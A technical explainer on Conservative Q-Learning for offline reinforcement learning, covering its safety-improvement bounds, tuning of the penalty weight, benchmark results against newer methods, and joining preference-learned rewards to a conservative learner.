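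*Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) proves the same identity and compares the penalty with its own, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ π · log(π/π_β), which is only 0.75 in the example. The two penalties differ most for actions that are very rare in the log. If C were ten times rarer there, its term in Σ π²/π_β would rise from 3.6 to 36, while its term in the KL divergence would rise from about 1.1 to 2.5. According to *Extreme Q-Learning*, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the most common logged behaviour and makes it more robust to random actions in the log.

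Theorem 3.5 applies to the version of CQL in which μ is the current policy. Under CQL(H), μ equals the current policy exactly only if that policy is the softmax of the Q-values.

### Safe improvement over the logged behaviour

A policy can do well in M̂ and badly in the real environment, M. Theorem 3.6 limits the damage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π* that maximises the objective above satisfies

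J(π*, M) ≥ J(π_β, M) − ζ

ζ = 2 · [C_r/(1 − γ) + γ · R_max · C_T/(1 − γ)²] · E[√(|A|/n(s)) · √(D(s) + 1)] − G

The constants C_r and C_T describe the sampling error in rewards and in next-state probabilities. Reward errors add up over an episode, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). Errors in next-state probabilities also make predictions of later states wrong, which gives the factor γ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, C_r is multiplied by 100 and R_max · C_T by 9,900. The 2 appears because the proof relates return in M̂ to return in M for both policies.

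The expectation measures how little data the log has for the states that π* visits in M̂. It grows with the number of actions, |A|, and with how far the policy departs from the log, and it shrinks as the number of records per state, n(s), increases. The final term, G, is how much higher the return of π* is than the behaviour policy's in M̂. It is at least α/(1 − γ) · E[D(s)], since otherwise the behaviour policy would have scored higher on the penalised objective. Raising α does not increase G indefinitely, because a heavier penalty also keeps the policy closer to the log, which reduces D.

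If G exceeds the sampling term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees an improvement, but this can take a lot of data. Suppose C_r, C_T and R_max are all 1, γ is 0.9, and every state has the example's three actions and divergence. The sampling term is then about 673/√n(s), which is 67 with 100 records per state, 6.7 with 10,000, and 0.67 with a million. No two policies' returns can differ by more than 20. The formula is also loose when π* is close to the behaviour policy. Even if the two are identical, so that π* cannot do worse, the sampling term remains positive because of the 1 added to D.

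*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines CQL with targets computed over several steps of the logged data. The method learns a mixture of the behaviour policy and a trained policy. The paper includes proofs that this mixture performs at least as well as the behaviour policy, which is a weak guarantee if that policy performed poorly, and that the method narrows the gap to the best policy. It describes both results as new for conservative value estimation.

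### Conditions on the penalty weight and the log

For Theorem 3.2 to give a lower bound despite sampling error, α must exceed the largest value of

c/(√n(s) · D(s))

over the logged states. With c = 10 and D = 2.78, the threshold is 0.36 for 100 records per state and 0.036 for 10,000. If D is 0.125, it is 8 for 100 records. In a state where the policy matches the log exactly, D is zero and no finite α satisfies the condition, since there is no penalty to offset a lucky sample. Kumar and colleagues' proof uses the smaller count of records for each state and action, which makes the threshold higher still. In practice C is unknown and D changes during training, so the formula shows how α should scale with the data but does not supply a setting.

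The proofs also rely on the earlier assumption that every action has a positive frequency in every logged state. The ventilator log is far from meeting it. Theorem 3.1 needs the condition only for actions that μ can select, but in CQL(H) μ is a softmax, which gives every action some probability.

Neural networks need a separate argument, which Kumar and colleagues begin with Q-functions that are weighted sums of fixed features. For these, they prove a lower bound on the value averaged over logged states, provided α is also large enough to outweigh the error from values the features cannot represent. They extend this result to networks that change almost linearly during a single small training step, and leave a rigorous analysis of CQL with deep networks to future work.

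### A guarantee under partial coverage

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives the first bound on how much data CQL needs when it represents Q-values with a general class of functions instead of a table. The bound compares the learned policy with the best policy instead of the behaviour policy, and requires the log to cover only the best policy's actions.

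They analyse episodes of H steps and choose the function f that minimises

E[f(s) − f(s, a)] + λ · E[(f(s, a) − T̂f(s, a))²]

Both averages are over the logged data, and T̂f is a Bellman target fitted to the same data. The weight λ multiplies the Bellman error instead of the penalty, so it corresponds to 1/(2α) in the earlier notation. The state value f(s) is a softened maximum. It is the highest average value that any choice of action probabilities can achieve after subtracting κ times their KL divergence from a fixed reference policy.

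The first average makes the method pessimistic. If f nearly satisfies the Bellman equation, its value at the start of an episode is roughly the average logged return plus the average excess f(s) − f(s, a) summed over the steps. Minimising the excess therefore lowers this starting value towards the average logged return.

Their Theorem 23 has these assumptions:

- The class of candidate functions, F, contains the optimal Q-function.
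- A second class, G, contains the exact Bellman target of every function in F. This property is known as Bellman completeness.
- The states logged at each step have the distribution that the logged actions at the previous step would produce.
- The return includes the KL charge with weight κ.

Coverage enters through C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and takes an action there and how often the pair appears in the log. If the best policy always takes an action that the log contains 10% of the time, and both visit the state equally often, the ratio is 10. If the best policy needs an unlogged action, C* is infinite and the bound is empty. Otherwise, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times

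H⁴/κ² · [λ · H² · log(|F| · |G|/δ)/n + H · C*/λ]

where n is the total number of records, and |F| and |G| are the numbers of functions in the two classes. The first term in the brackets is the estimation error, which is smaller when λ is small. The second grows with poor coverage and is smaller when λ is large. The best compromise has λ proportional to √n and gives a bound proportional to

H^5.5/κ² · √(C* · log(|F| · |G|/δ)/n)

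Quadrupling the number of records halves the bound, while doubling the episode length multiplies it by about 45. Since λ corresponds to 1/(2α), the best penalty weight α shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as the threshold in Theorem 3.2.

The bound becomes infinite as κ approaches zero, so it does not cover a learner that simply maximises reward. Liu and colleagues prove that any offline algorithm needs some additional condition of this kind. In their counterexample, two first actions have almost the same optimal value. One leads to a state where the logged action earns 1. The other leads to a state where the logged action earns 0 and, of two unlogged actions, one earns 1 and the other −2. The second state's optimal value is 1, because an optimal policy would take the unlogged action that earns 1. The learner can't identify that action from the data, so the best it can do is take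 the logged action and earn 0. A very small difference in optimal value can therefore lead to a large loss, and the data needed to avoid it can grow without limit as the difference shrinks and the number of states increases.

### Where noisy rewards enter

All these results treat the logged rewards as samples of the true reward. Kumar and colleagues assume that the average reward r̄ over n records of the same state and action satisfies, with high probability,

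|r̄ − r(s, a)| ≤ C_r/√n

They make a matching assumption, with constant C_T, about the observed frequencies of next states. The error in the Bellman target is then at most

(C_r + 2γ · C_T · R_max/(1 − γ))/√n

This is the source of the sampling terms in Theorems 3.1 and 3.2. The square root comes from averaging. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of σ and their errors are independent, the average of n of them has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose a treatment ends with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 60% of patients survive. The true average is 0.2 and the standard deviation of one reward is 0.98. The standard deviation of the average is 0.098 over 100 records and 0.0098 over 10,000. The constants grow with √log(1/δ), so a hundredfold reduction in the chance δ that the guarantee fails, from 5% to 0.05%, raises them by only about 60%.

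The shrinkage depends on the errors averaging zero. Liu and colleagues also assume this, since they require the expected logged reward for each state and action to equal the true reward. An error shared by all records of an action remains in r̄ however large n becomes, and neither C_r/√n nor the threshold for α accounts for it.

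## How the algorithm is tuned and how well it performs

The theory gives no usable value for the penalty weight α, and in practice a value that works well on one logged dataset can give very poor results on another.

### What α does at its extremes

At α = 0 the penalty disappears and CQL becomes an ordinary actor-critic or Q-learning method, with the usual overestimation. Kumar and colleagues report that plain soft actor-critic, run on expert logs from three simulated robots, scored between −1.9 and 0.7 on the D4RL scale, about the level of a random policy.

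A very large α makes CQL imitate the log, because the chi-squared charge outweighs any gain in reward. Take a single decision between two actions. The first earns 1 and makes up 10% of the log, and the second earns 0 and makes up 90%. If the policy takes the first action with probability p, CQL maximises

p − α · (p − 0.1)²/0.09

The best p is 0.1 + 0.045/α, up to a limit of 1.

| α | Probability of the better action |
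|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.1045 |

At α = 10 the policy hardly differs from the logged behavior. If the rewards were 10 and 0, every α in the table would have to be ten times larger to give the same policies. The small α is right if the first action really earns 1, but risky if that estimate comes from a few records with high rewards by chance.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ACL-QL*, compared CQL at four fixed values of α on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained it on four D4RL logs: one from a random policy, one from a mediocre ("medium") policy, one with the experience gathered while training such a policy ("medium-replay"), and one combining medium and expert behaviour.

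| Log | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.8 | 26.1 | 21.8 | 6.8 |
| Medium | 56.2 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Medium-replay | 14.1 | 46.4 | 46.7 | 43.6 |
| Medium-expert | 54.9 | 78.2 | 67.5 | 85.3 |

A heavy penalty is best for the medium-expert log and worst for the random one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to imitation, which helps only if the logged behaviour is good. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, since simply copying the medium-expert log scores only 44.0 in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. How much a good policy is penalised probably matters too. If half the records in a state come from an expert whose actions differ from those in the other half, a policy that copies only the expert doubles the frequency of the expert's actions and has a divergence of 2 − 1 = 1. In a random log, a good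 action might make up 1% of the records, and a policy that always takes it has a divergence of 100 − 1 = 99.

### Fixed and automatic settings

The simplest option is to fix α in advance. For Atari video games, Kumar and colleagues used α = 1 when the log held 10% of the available data and α = 4 when it held 1%. This fourfold increase roughly agrees with the theory, in which a tenfold cut in data multiplies the required α by √10, or about 3.2.

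For the robot tasks they let the program adjust α during training. The user chooses a target, b, for the gap between the log-sum-exp and the value of the logged action:

gap = E[log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, a)]

Training then minimises the following expression over Q while maximising it over α ≥ 0:

α · (gap − b) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²]

α rises when the gap exceeds b, which strengthens the penalty, and falls towards zero when the gap is below b. Adjusting α this way worked much better in the hardest mazes than fixing it at 5. In one medium-sized maze, the average return was 0.53 instead of 0.21, out of a possible 1. The difference was small on most of the simpler robot tasks.

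The method requires choosing b instead of α, and a poor choice of b can still make the Q-values far too low or too high. With b = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the Q-values fell to around minus one million. With b = 10, the Q-values on some logs of human demonstrations rose above one million. Kumar and colleagues chose b = 5 for the human demonstrations and b = 10 for the locomotion tasks.

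The failure at b = 2 may occur because b is below the smallest possible gap, in which case the gap always exceeds b and α grows without end. The log-sum-exp is the maximum, over action distributions, of average Q plus entropy, so it is at least the average Q of the logged actions plus their entropy. The gap therefore can't be smaller than the entropy of the logged behaviour. This minimum is log 4, or about 1.39, for four equally common actions, and 6 · log 2, or about 4.2, for a robot with six controls, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

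### Choosing α without running the policy

Kumar and colleagues chose b by looking only at the predicted Q-values, without running the policy. This check catches runaway values in either direction. It is less useful for choosing between stable settings, such as α = 1 and α = 20 on the random HalfCheetah log, whose scores differ by a factor of four. Picking the setting with the highest predicted value would be a mistake, since a weaker penalty raises the predictions whether or not the policy improves. Wu and colleagues use the highest average Q-value only to choose among checkpoints of the same training run.

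Benchmark studies often avoid the problem by testing policies in the simulator. Ni, Derman and colleagues describe this as common practice in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026), and they tune their own method this way, separately for each log. These scores show what a method can achieve when it is tuned using trial runs, which a hospital could not allow.

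Kumar and colleagues found that an actor learning rate of 0.0001 beat their default of 0.00003 on some tasks but did badly on human demonstrations. They trained for a fixed million steps because offline Q-learning has no equivalent of a validation error to show when to stop. *Peng's Q(λ)* cites three earlier studies that found CQL extremely sensitive to α. Reported scores vary between papers. For CQL on the medium-expert HalfCheetah log, *Peng's Q(λ)* gives 75.6, Wu and colleagues quote 91.6, and Ni and colleagues list 95.0.

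### The original results

All the scores in this section come from training and testing with each task's own reward.

In 2020, CQL's largest gains were on logs that mixed good and bad behaviour. On a log of random and expert behaviour for the hopping robot, it scored 110.5, while the best earlier method scored 11.1. For a two-legged walking robot, the scores were 91.1 and 2.7. Kumar and colleagues say policy constraints do poorly on such data because most of them need a model of the behaviour policy, which is hard to fit when the records come from several sources. On logs from a single policy, CQL was about level with the best alternatives. On the medium log for the walking robot, it scored 79.2, while the best alternative scored 81.3.

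The AntMaze tasks require a four-legged robot to reach a goal by combining parts of logged routes, even if no single route solves the whole task. In the two medium-sized mazes, CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7, and no earlier method scored above 8. In the two large mazes, it scored 15.8 and 14.9, and the earlier methods all scored zero.

On Atari games, Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with two other forms of deep Q-learning, QR-DQN and REM, using 1% of the data an online learner had collected.

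| Game | CQL | Better of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.3 | −6.9 (REM) |
| Breakout | 61.1 | 11.0 (REM) |
| Q*bert | 14,012.0 | 383.6 (QR-DQN) |
| Seaquest | 779.4 | 672.9 (QR-DQN) |
| Asterix | 592.4 | 386.5 (REM) |

With 10% of the data, the advantage was smaller, and CQL scored lower than one of the other methods on Seaquest and Asterix. Plain imitation also remained competitive on some robot datasets. On one dataset for the robotic hand with a pen, imitation scored 56.9 and the better version of CQL scored 40.3.

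### How CQL ranks now

CQL is now a baseline that newer methods usually beat. *Peng's Q(λ)*, from 2026, compares nine methods, including its own. On 15 locomotion logs, CQL comes eighth, ahead of only plain imitation, although the two methods ranked just above it are close. It comes last on eight robotic-hand logs, just behind imitation, and fifth of the eight methods with complete AntMaze results. Ni and colleagues report averages for 15 methods on 12 locomotion logs. CQL comes 14th with an average of 61.6, and the best method, VIPO, averages 83.6. Most of the methods above CQL learn a model of the environment, and many are also conservative.

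### Over-conservatism

One reason for the low ranking is that CQL often lowers values more than it needs to. Wu and colleagues compared average Q-values on the medium HalfCheetah log. Soft actor-critic averaged 826 with access to the simulator and 1,569 when it learned from the log alone, while CQL with α = 10 averaged 273. On the random log, soft actor-critic with simulator access averaged 234 and CQL averaged −19. The comparison is rough because each average comes from a different policy, but the differences are large.

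Low values do no harm if the actions are still ranked correctly. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that CQL's penalty also damages the ranking by making values drop sharply at the edge of the data. The policy then cannot use what the network has learned about good actions close to the logged ones. They propose allowing an unlogged action's value to be too high, as long as it stays below the value of the best logged action in the same state.

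**Mildly Conservative Q-Learning (MCQ)** replaces CQL's penalty with a second regression target. In its ideal form, every unlogged action receives the value

max over logged a′ of Q(s, a′) − δ

where δ is a very small positive number. In the earlier ventilator example, MCQ would give both unlogged settings a value just under 0.51, the higher of the two logged estimates, which removes the false maximum of 0.70. CQL would keep pushing both of them down.

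With continuous actions the program cannot easily tell which actions are unlogged, so MCQ trains on all the actions that the policy proposes:

w · E[(Q(s, a) − y)²] + (1 − w) · E[(Q(s, a_π) − y′)²]

The first term is the usual Bellman error on the log. In the second, a_π is an action from the current policy, and y′ is the highest Q-value among N actions drawn from a fitted model of the behaviour policy. The weight w balances the two terms. MCQ therefore needs the behaviour model that CQL was designed to avoid, and errors in the model can bring overestimation back. If the model differs from the true behaviour policy by at most ε in total variation, Lyu and colleagues bound the excess in the average of y′ by

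(1 − (1 − 2ε)^N) · R_max/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and N = 10, this is 18% of the largest possible return, so the guarantee is useful only if the model is very accurate.

**Cal-QL** addresses a problem that appears when a policy trained offline continues learning online. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained CQL offline on a simulated pick-and-place task, then continued training it online. Its performance fell at first and recovered only as the Q-values rose to a realistic level. Suppose the learned policy is really worth 0.6, but CQL estimates it at 0.1. If the robot tries a worse action and gets 0.3, that action looks like an improvement, so the policy switches to it.

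Cal-QL prevents this by putting a floor under the values. It changes the penalty to

α · (E_π[max(Q(s, a), V_β(s))] − E_β[Q(s, a)])

where V_β(s) is the value of the logged behaviour, which the program can estimate from the returns in the log. Once an action's value falls below V_β(s), the maximum no longer depends on Q and the downward push stops. If the logged behaviour is worth 0.4 in the example, the floor keeps the policy's estimated value near or above 0.4, and the action that earned 0.3 no longer looks attractive. The method outperformed its competitors on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks. The floor is low if the logged behaviour was poor, so it should help less there.

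**ACL-QL**, the method of Wu and colleagues, replaces the single α with two learned weights for each state and action:

E_μ[w_μ(s, a) · Q(s, a)] − E_β[w_β(s, a) · Q(s, a)]

In a table, the update becomes

new Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − (w_μ(s, a) · μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − w_β(s, a))

which is CQL's update if both weights equal α. Training pushes the weights to keep each Q-value between the ordinary value and CQL's, and to penalise good actions less. For a logged action, "good" means a high average of two numbers, the immediate reward and the return from that point on, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An unlogged action takes its score from the logged action in the same state and loses points for its distance from it.

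Removing both the ranking by quality and the rule that keeps the weights positive lowered the score on the medium-expert HalfCheetah log from 87.4 to 42.6. The full method also scored 28.5 on the random log, so one configuration came close to or beat the best fixed α on both logs. The method still uses α to define the lower limit on the values. Wu and colleagues set α to 10 or 20 for locomotion and between 1 and 20 for the robotic hand.

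*Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026) instead makes α depend on how familiar an action is. A separate network gives each action a familiarity score M between 0 and 1, and the basic rule is α(s, a) = α₀ · (1 − M(s, a)). Most scores were high, which made the penalty too weak, so Zhou, Luo and Huang added a nonlinear correction. The method also uses an expert's judgments of which of two actions is better, so any gain over CQL comes partly from extra information.

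**Conservative Peng's Q(λ) (CPQL)** keeps CQL's penalty and changes the Bellman target. For consecutive logged steps i, i + 1 and so on, the target is

y_i = r_i + γ · [(1 − λ) · Q(s_{i+1}, a′) + λ · y_{i+1}]

where a′ is the current policy's action. The last part, y_{i+1}, is built from the rewards that actually followed in the log. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary target. In the ventilator example, the excess one step before the last decision was 0.18. If λ is 0.5 and the logged treatment really led to an outcome of 0.50, the target is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.54, and the excess is only 0.09. There is less overestimation to correct, so a smaller α is enough. The disadvantage is that the values now partly describe the logged behaviour. *Peng's Q(λ)* warns that ordinary one-step targets can be better when that behaviour was poor.

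The next table shows published scores averaged over three locomotion robots. The first three columns of scores come from *Peng's Q(λ)* and the last two from Wu and colleagues.

| Log | CQL | MCQ | CPQL | CQL | ACL-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| Medium | 57.8 | 77.9 | 85.4 | 58.3 | 82.3 |
| Medium-replay | 72.0 | 83.2 | 86.9 | 72.6 | 83.9 |
| Medium-expert | 96.4 | 104.3 | 106.5 | 101.9 | 102.7 |
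| All four | 59.1 | 72.8 | 77.3 | 60.7 | 74.3 |

All three methods gain most on the random and medium logs, where staying close to the logged behaviour hurts performance most, and least on the medium-expert logs. The gains do not extend to every task, since MCQ averages 46.4 over the six AntMaze logs, compared with 50.6 for CQL and 66.3 for CPQL, and almost always fails in the large mazes.

### The case for doing without explicit conservatism

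Ni and colleagues question whether offline learning needs deliberate pessimism. A conservative method optimises for the worst environment consistent with the log. Their Bayesian alternative maximises the average return over all plausible environments, weighted by their probability given the log. Its policy also has a memory, so it can infer which environment it is in as it acts.

They illustrate the difference with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The log contains only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently conservative learner always plays that machine and wins about 50 rounds. A Bayesian learner tries the unknown machine for, say, ten rounds and keeps playing it if it pays better. If the unknown machine pays out 90% of the time, the Bayesian learner wins about 90 rounds in total, 40 more than the conservative one. If it pays out 10% of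 the time, the Bayesian learner goes back to the first machine and wins about 46, only four fewer.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment on the log and lets the policy practise inside them. Without a penalty, something else has to control overestimation, and they use long simulated runs. After H simulated steps, the target is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_(H−1) + γ^H · Q(s_H, a_H)

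After a run of H steps, the uncertain Q-value has a weight of γ^H. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. The models' own errors accumulate over a long run, so the program stops a run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. NEUBAY doesn't lower any rewards or values, but it still uses uncertainty to decide how far to rely on its models.

On the 12 locomotion logs, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, well above CQL's 61.6 and a little below the best conservative method. Long runs were essential. When Ni and colleagues shortened them by setting a stricter limit on disagreement (the level that 90% of the logged data stay under), the average fell to 22.5 and the estimated values were often far too high. A small penalty on uncertain rewards barely changed the average (79.8 to 80.4), but the largest they tested reduced it to 57.4.

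These results show that explicit conservatism is unnecessary on some logs but still valuable on others. On the medium log for the hopping robot, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across all 33 logs in the study, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 with low-quality behaviour and 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. On AntMaze it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best method that learns a model, and adding penalties lowered its score.

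The Bayesian approach also assumes that the policy may experiment once it is in use. Ten bad rounds on a slot machine do little harm, but experimenting in intensive care means trying an unfamiliar ventilator setting on a patient. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing the penalty back where safety is critical.

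## How rewards are learned and joined to a conservative learner

The benchmark logs behind CQL's published scores record a reward at every step, but many practical logs do not. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Ren and Xie note that a log may hold only a final score, a record of whether a patient recovered, or a person's choice between two finished attempts. A log may also come from a different task. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown taught a simulated robot to circle a maze from a log that contained only trips between random points.

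Writing a reward by hand takes effort and expertise. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) wrote one for three simulated driving tasks and revised it several times. It had eight parts, including +20 for reaching the goal, −40 for a collision and −0.3 for each time step. Policies trained with this reward succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 71% for policies trained by the same offline algorithm with a reward learned from paid annotators' judgements.

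### Sources of learned rewards

One source of learned rewards is a classifier that the developer trains on examples of successful and unsuccessful states, using its output as the reward. According to the lecture slides in Stanford CS 224R's *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning*, a learner may find states unlike the training examples that the classifier wrongly rates as successes. The slides' remedy is to let the policy act, add the states it visits to the unsuccessful examples, and retrain the classifier. Some of those states will be successes labeled as failures, but if the original successes make up half of every training batch, the classifier should still give successful states a score of at least 0.5. This remedy can't be used offline because it needs new trials.

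People can also score recorded behaviour, for example as good, average or bad. If they score a whole attempt, the reward model is trained so that its step rewards add up to the score. Ren and Xie prove that the number of scored attempts needed to come within ε of the best policy's return grows as H⁴/ε², where H is the number of steps per attempt, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. No algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Their worst-case example has only two actions and fully predictable transitions, so the difficulty comes from compressing H rewards into one number.

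Rewards are most commonly learned from preference labels, which are judgements that one of two segments of behaviour is better than the other. The Stanford slides describe comparisons as easier to give than scores, although Yuan and colleagues note that rating a single segment can be less demanding than comparing two. Ren and Xie's upper bound for comparisons grows with H in the same way as their bound for scores.

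### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Let R̂(A) be the sum of the learned rewards r̂ over the steps of segment A. The model assumes that a person prefers segment B to segment A with probability

P(B over A) = exp(R̂(B)) / (exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(A) − R̂(B)))

Only the difference between the two sums matters. Let y be 1 if the person chose B, 0 if they chose A, and 0.5 for a tie. Training minimises the average of

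−y · log P(B over A) − (1 − y) · log P(A over B)

Suppose a clinician compares two recorded stretches of ventilation, and the current reward model gives their steps these rewards:

| Segment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the clinician prefers B. The loss is 0.31 if the clinician chooses B and 1.31 if the clinician chooses A. If the clinician chooses A, the derivative of the loss has size 0.73 for each of the six rewards. With the rewards stored in a table and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step raises each of A's rewards by 0.073 and lowers each of B's by the same amount. The predicted chance of A rises from 27% to 36%.

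All three steps of A gain equally because the label doesn't show which of them made A better. The model can learn to separate good steps from bad ones only from other comparisons that include them. People also may not judge by the sum. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, point out that a person may attend to one part of a segment and ignore the rest.

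### The undetermined offset and scale

Adding a constant c to every step's reward raises the sum for a segment of L steps by cL. If both segments have L steps, the difference between their sums does not change, and neither does the loss. In the example, adding 5 to every reward gives sums of 15.6 and 16.6, and the predicted chance of B is still 73%. Comparisons of equal-length segments therefore cannot determine the constant.

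The offset is harmless if every episode has the same length, because it changes every policy's value by the same amount, but it matters if episodes can end early. With γ = 0.99, an offset of +0.1 adds 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 to the value of a robot that stays upright forever, but only 0.1 to that of a robot that falls after one step. An offset of −0.1 would favor falling early.

The scale depends on how noisy the developer assumes the labels to be. Shin and colleagues give a version of the formula with a parameter β:

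P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R̂(B) − R̂(A))))

A large β means that people nearly always choose the segment with the higher reward. The labels determine only the product β · (R̂(B) − R̂(A)). If annotators choose B 73% of the time, this product must be 1, so the difference in reward is 1 if β = 1 and 0.1 if β = 10.

If the labels are perfectly consistent, even the product has no finite best value, because the loss for a correct prediction keeps falling as the rewards grow. The loss is 0.31 at a difference of 1 and 0.007 at a difference of 5. The final scale then depends on when training stops and on the network's design. For example, Yuan and colleagues limit each reward from their simplest network to between −1 and 1. The scale matters for CQL because α has to be chosen to suit it.

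### From recorded segments to a policy

Shin and colleagues call their method Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL). It joins reward learning to an offline algorithm in five steps:

1. Draw random pairs of segments from the log and choose the most informative pair.
2. Show both segments to a person and record which one the person prefers.
3. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and return to step 1 until the budget for labels runs out.
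4. Use the reward model to assign a reward to every step in the log.
5. Run CQL or another offline algorithm on the completed log.

The person watches only recordings, so the method needs no simulator and no new trials. Steps 4 and 5 are separate from the rest, so the developer can change the offline algorithm without collecting new labels.

To choose informative pairs, OPRL trains seven reward models from different random starting weights. If a fraction p of them predict that the person will prefer A, their disagreement is p(1 − p), which is 0.245 for a four-to-three split and zero when they all agree. Shin and colleagues also tested information gain, which is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the average of each model's uncertainty. If half the models give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the gain is 0.37. If they all give it 50%, the gain is zero because their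 predictions are identical. Dropout can replace the seven models and takes less computation. It uses one network to make 30 predictions, with different units randomly switched off each time.

Training used few labels. In two maze tasks, it started with five random pairs and added one per round. For HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, it started with 50 pairs and added ten per round. The logs for the small maze and HalfCheetah each held a million steps. In most tests, a program labeled each pair by choosing the segment with the higher true return. In a study with six people, the version using ensemble disagreement scored 122.6 in the medium maze with the participants' pooled labels, compared with 134.6 with the true reward.

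The main results use a form of weighted imitation, but an appendix repeats some tests with CQL. In the next table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the result with the true reward. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Task, with CQL | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
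| Small maze | 87.0 | 54.8 | 100.4 | 102.3 | 95.2 |
| Medium maze | 41.1 | 33.1 | 115.4 | 1.6 | 34.5 |
| Hopping robot | 32.1 | 28.7 | 17.5 | 35.9 | 42.0 |

Shin and colleagues suggest that dropout suits CQL better than an ensemble does. The medium maze results give little support for this, and three runs are too few to rank the query methods. The reward models' accuracy does not explain the scores. In the medium maze, the models that led to scores of 115.4 and 1.6 correctly predicted 82% and 80% of unseen comparisons after ten rounds. For the hopping robot, accuracy was 92% to 97%, yet CQL never scored above 42. A model can rank whole segments correctly and still distribute the reward wrongly among their steps, and CQL learns from the individual steps.

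### Which reward predictions CQL uses

With a learned reward, the Bellman target becomes

r̂(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, a′)

The state s and action a both come from the log. The next action a′ may be unlogged, but the target uses only its Q-value, and the penalty also uses only Q-values for unlogged actions. CQL, which does not learn a model of the environment, therefore uses the reward model only at logged steps. If the reward model predicted a reward of +50 for a ventilator setting that no clinician had used in a given state, CQL would learn the same policy as if the prediction were −50. A method that trains its policy on simulated steps also needs rewards for situations outside the log, and errors in those rewards can make the policy worse.

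The policy can still exploit a reward error at a logged step, and that step may not be in any labelled segment. Fifteen comparisons cover 30 segments, so if each segment had 50 steps, the labels would cover at most 1,500 of a million steps, or 0.15%. Suppose clinicians chose a setting 10,000 times in some state, but no labelled segment includes it. The penalty would probably do little to lower the setting's value, because action coverage is excellent. But label coverage is zero, so the reward model extrapolates from other settings and assigns the same reward all 10,000 times.

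A few labeled comparisons can be enough if the reward model extrapolates well. In *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 2, 50 and 2,000 comparisons, then ran implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that avoids evaluating unlogged actions. The average scores on nine locomotion logs were 64.8, 76.9 and 78.8. A second version of their reward model led to a slightly higher average with 50 comparisons than with 2,000 (81.3 against 79.3), perhaps because some of the extra labels were ambiguous. The score of 64.8 with two comparisons is weak evidence that the reward model learned much from them, since Shin and colleagues found that some of these logs produce good policies even with uninformative rewards.

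### The case for a conservative learner

When a policy can act during training, people can watch it, notice bad behaviour that has a high learned reward, and label it. Trying the behaviour would not expose the mistake without those labels, because the reward model would give the same wrong reward again. In offline training, there is no new behaviour to watch. CQL cannot correct the reward, but its penalty for departing from the logged data limits how far the policy can move towards wrongly rewarded behaviour.

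The penalty also keeps the policy near behaviour that annotators could have judged, since every segment they might be shown comes from the log. However, with so few labels, much of that behaviour was never judged.

CQL's results with a learned reward depend heavily on the reward model. Yuan and colleagues recruited about 100 annotators with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. They gave the annotators worked examples and discarded labels from those who did badly on a set of expert-labelled comparisons. Pang and colleagues later used the same labels. The next table shows CQL's scores with four rewards, the first three from Yuan and colleagues and the last from Pang and colleagues.

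| Reward | Average over nine locomotion logs | Hopping robot, medium-replay log |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 78.3 | 95.1 |
| Learned, simple network | 50.1 | 1.8 |
| Learned, transformer | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| Learned, diffusion model | 77.6 | 82.6 |

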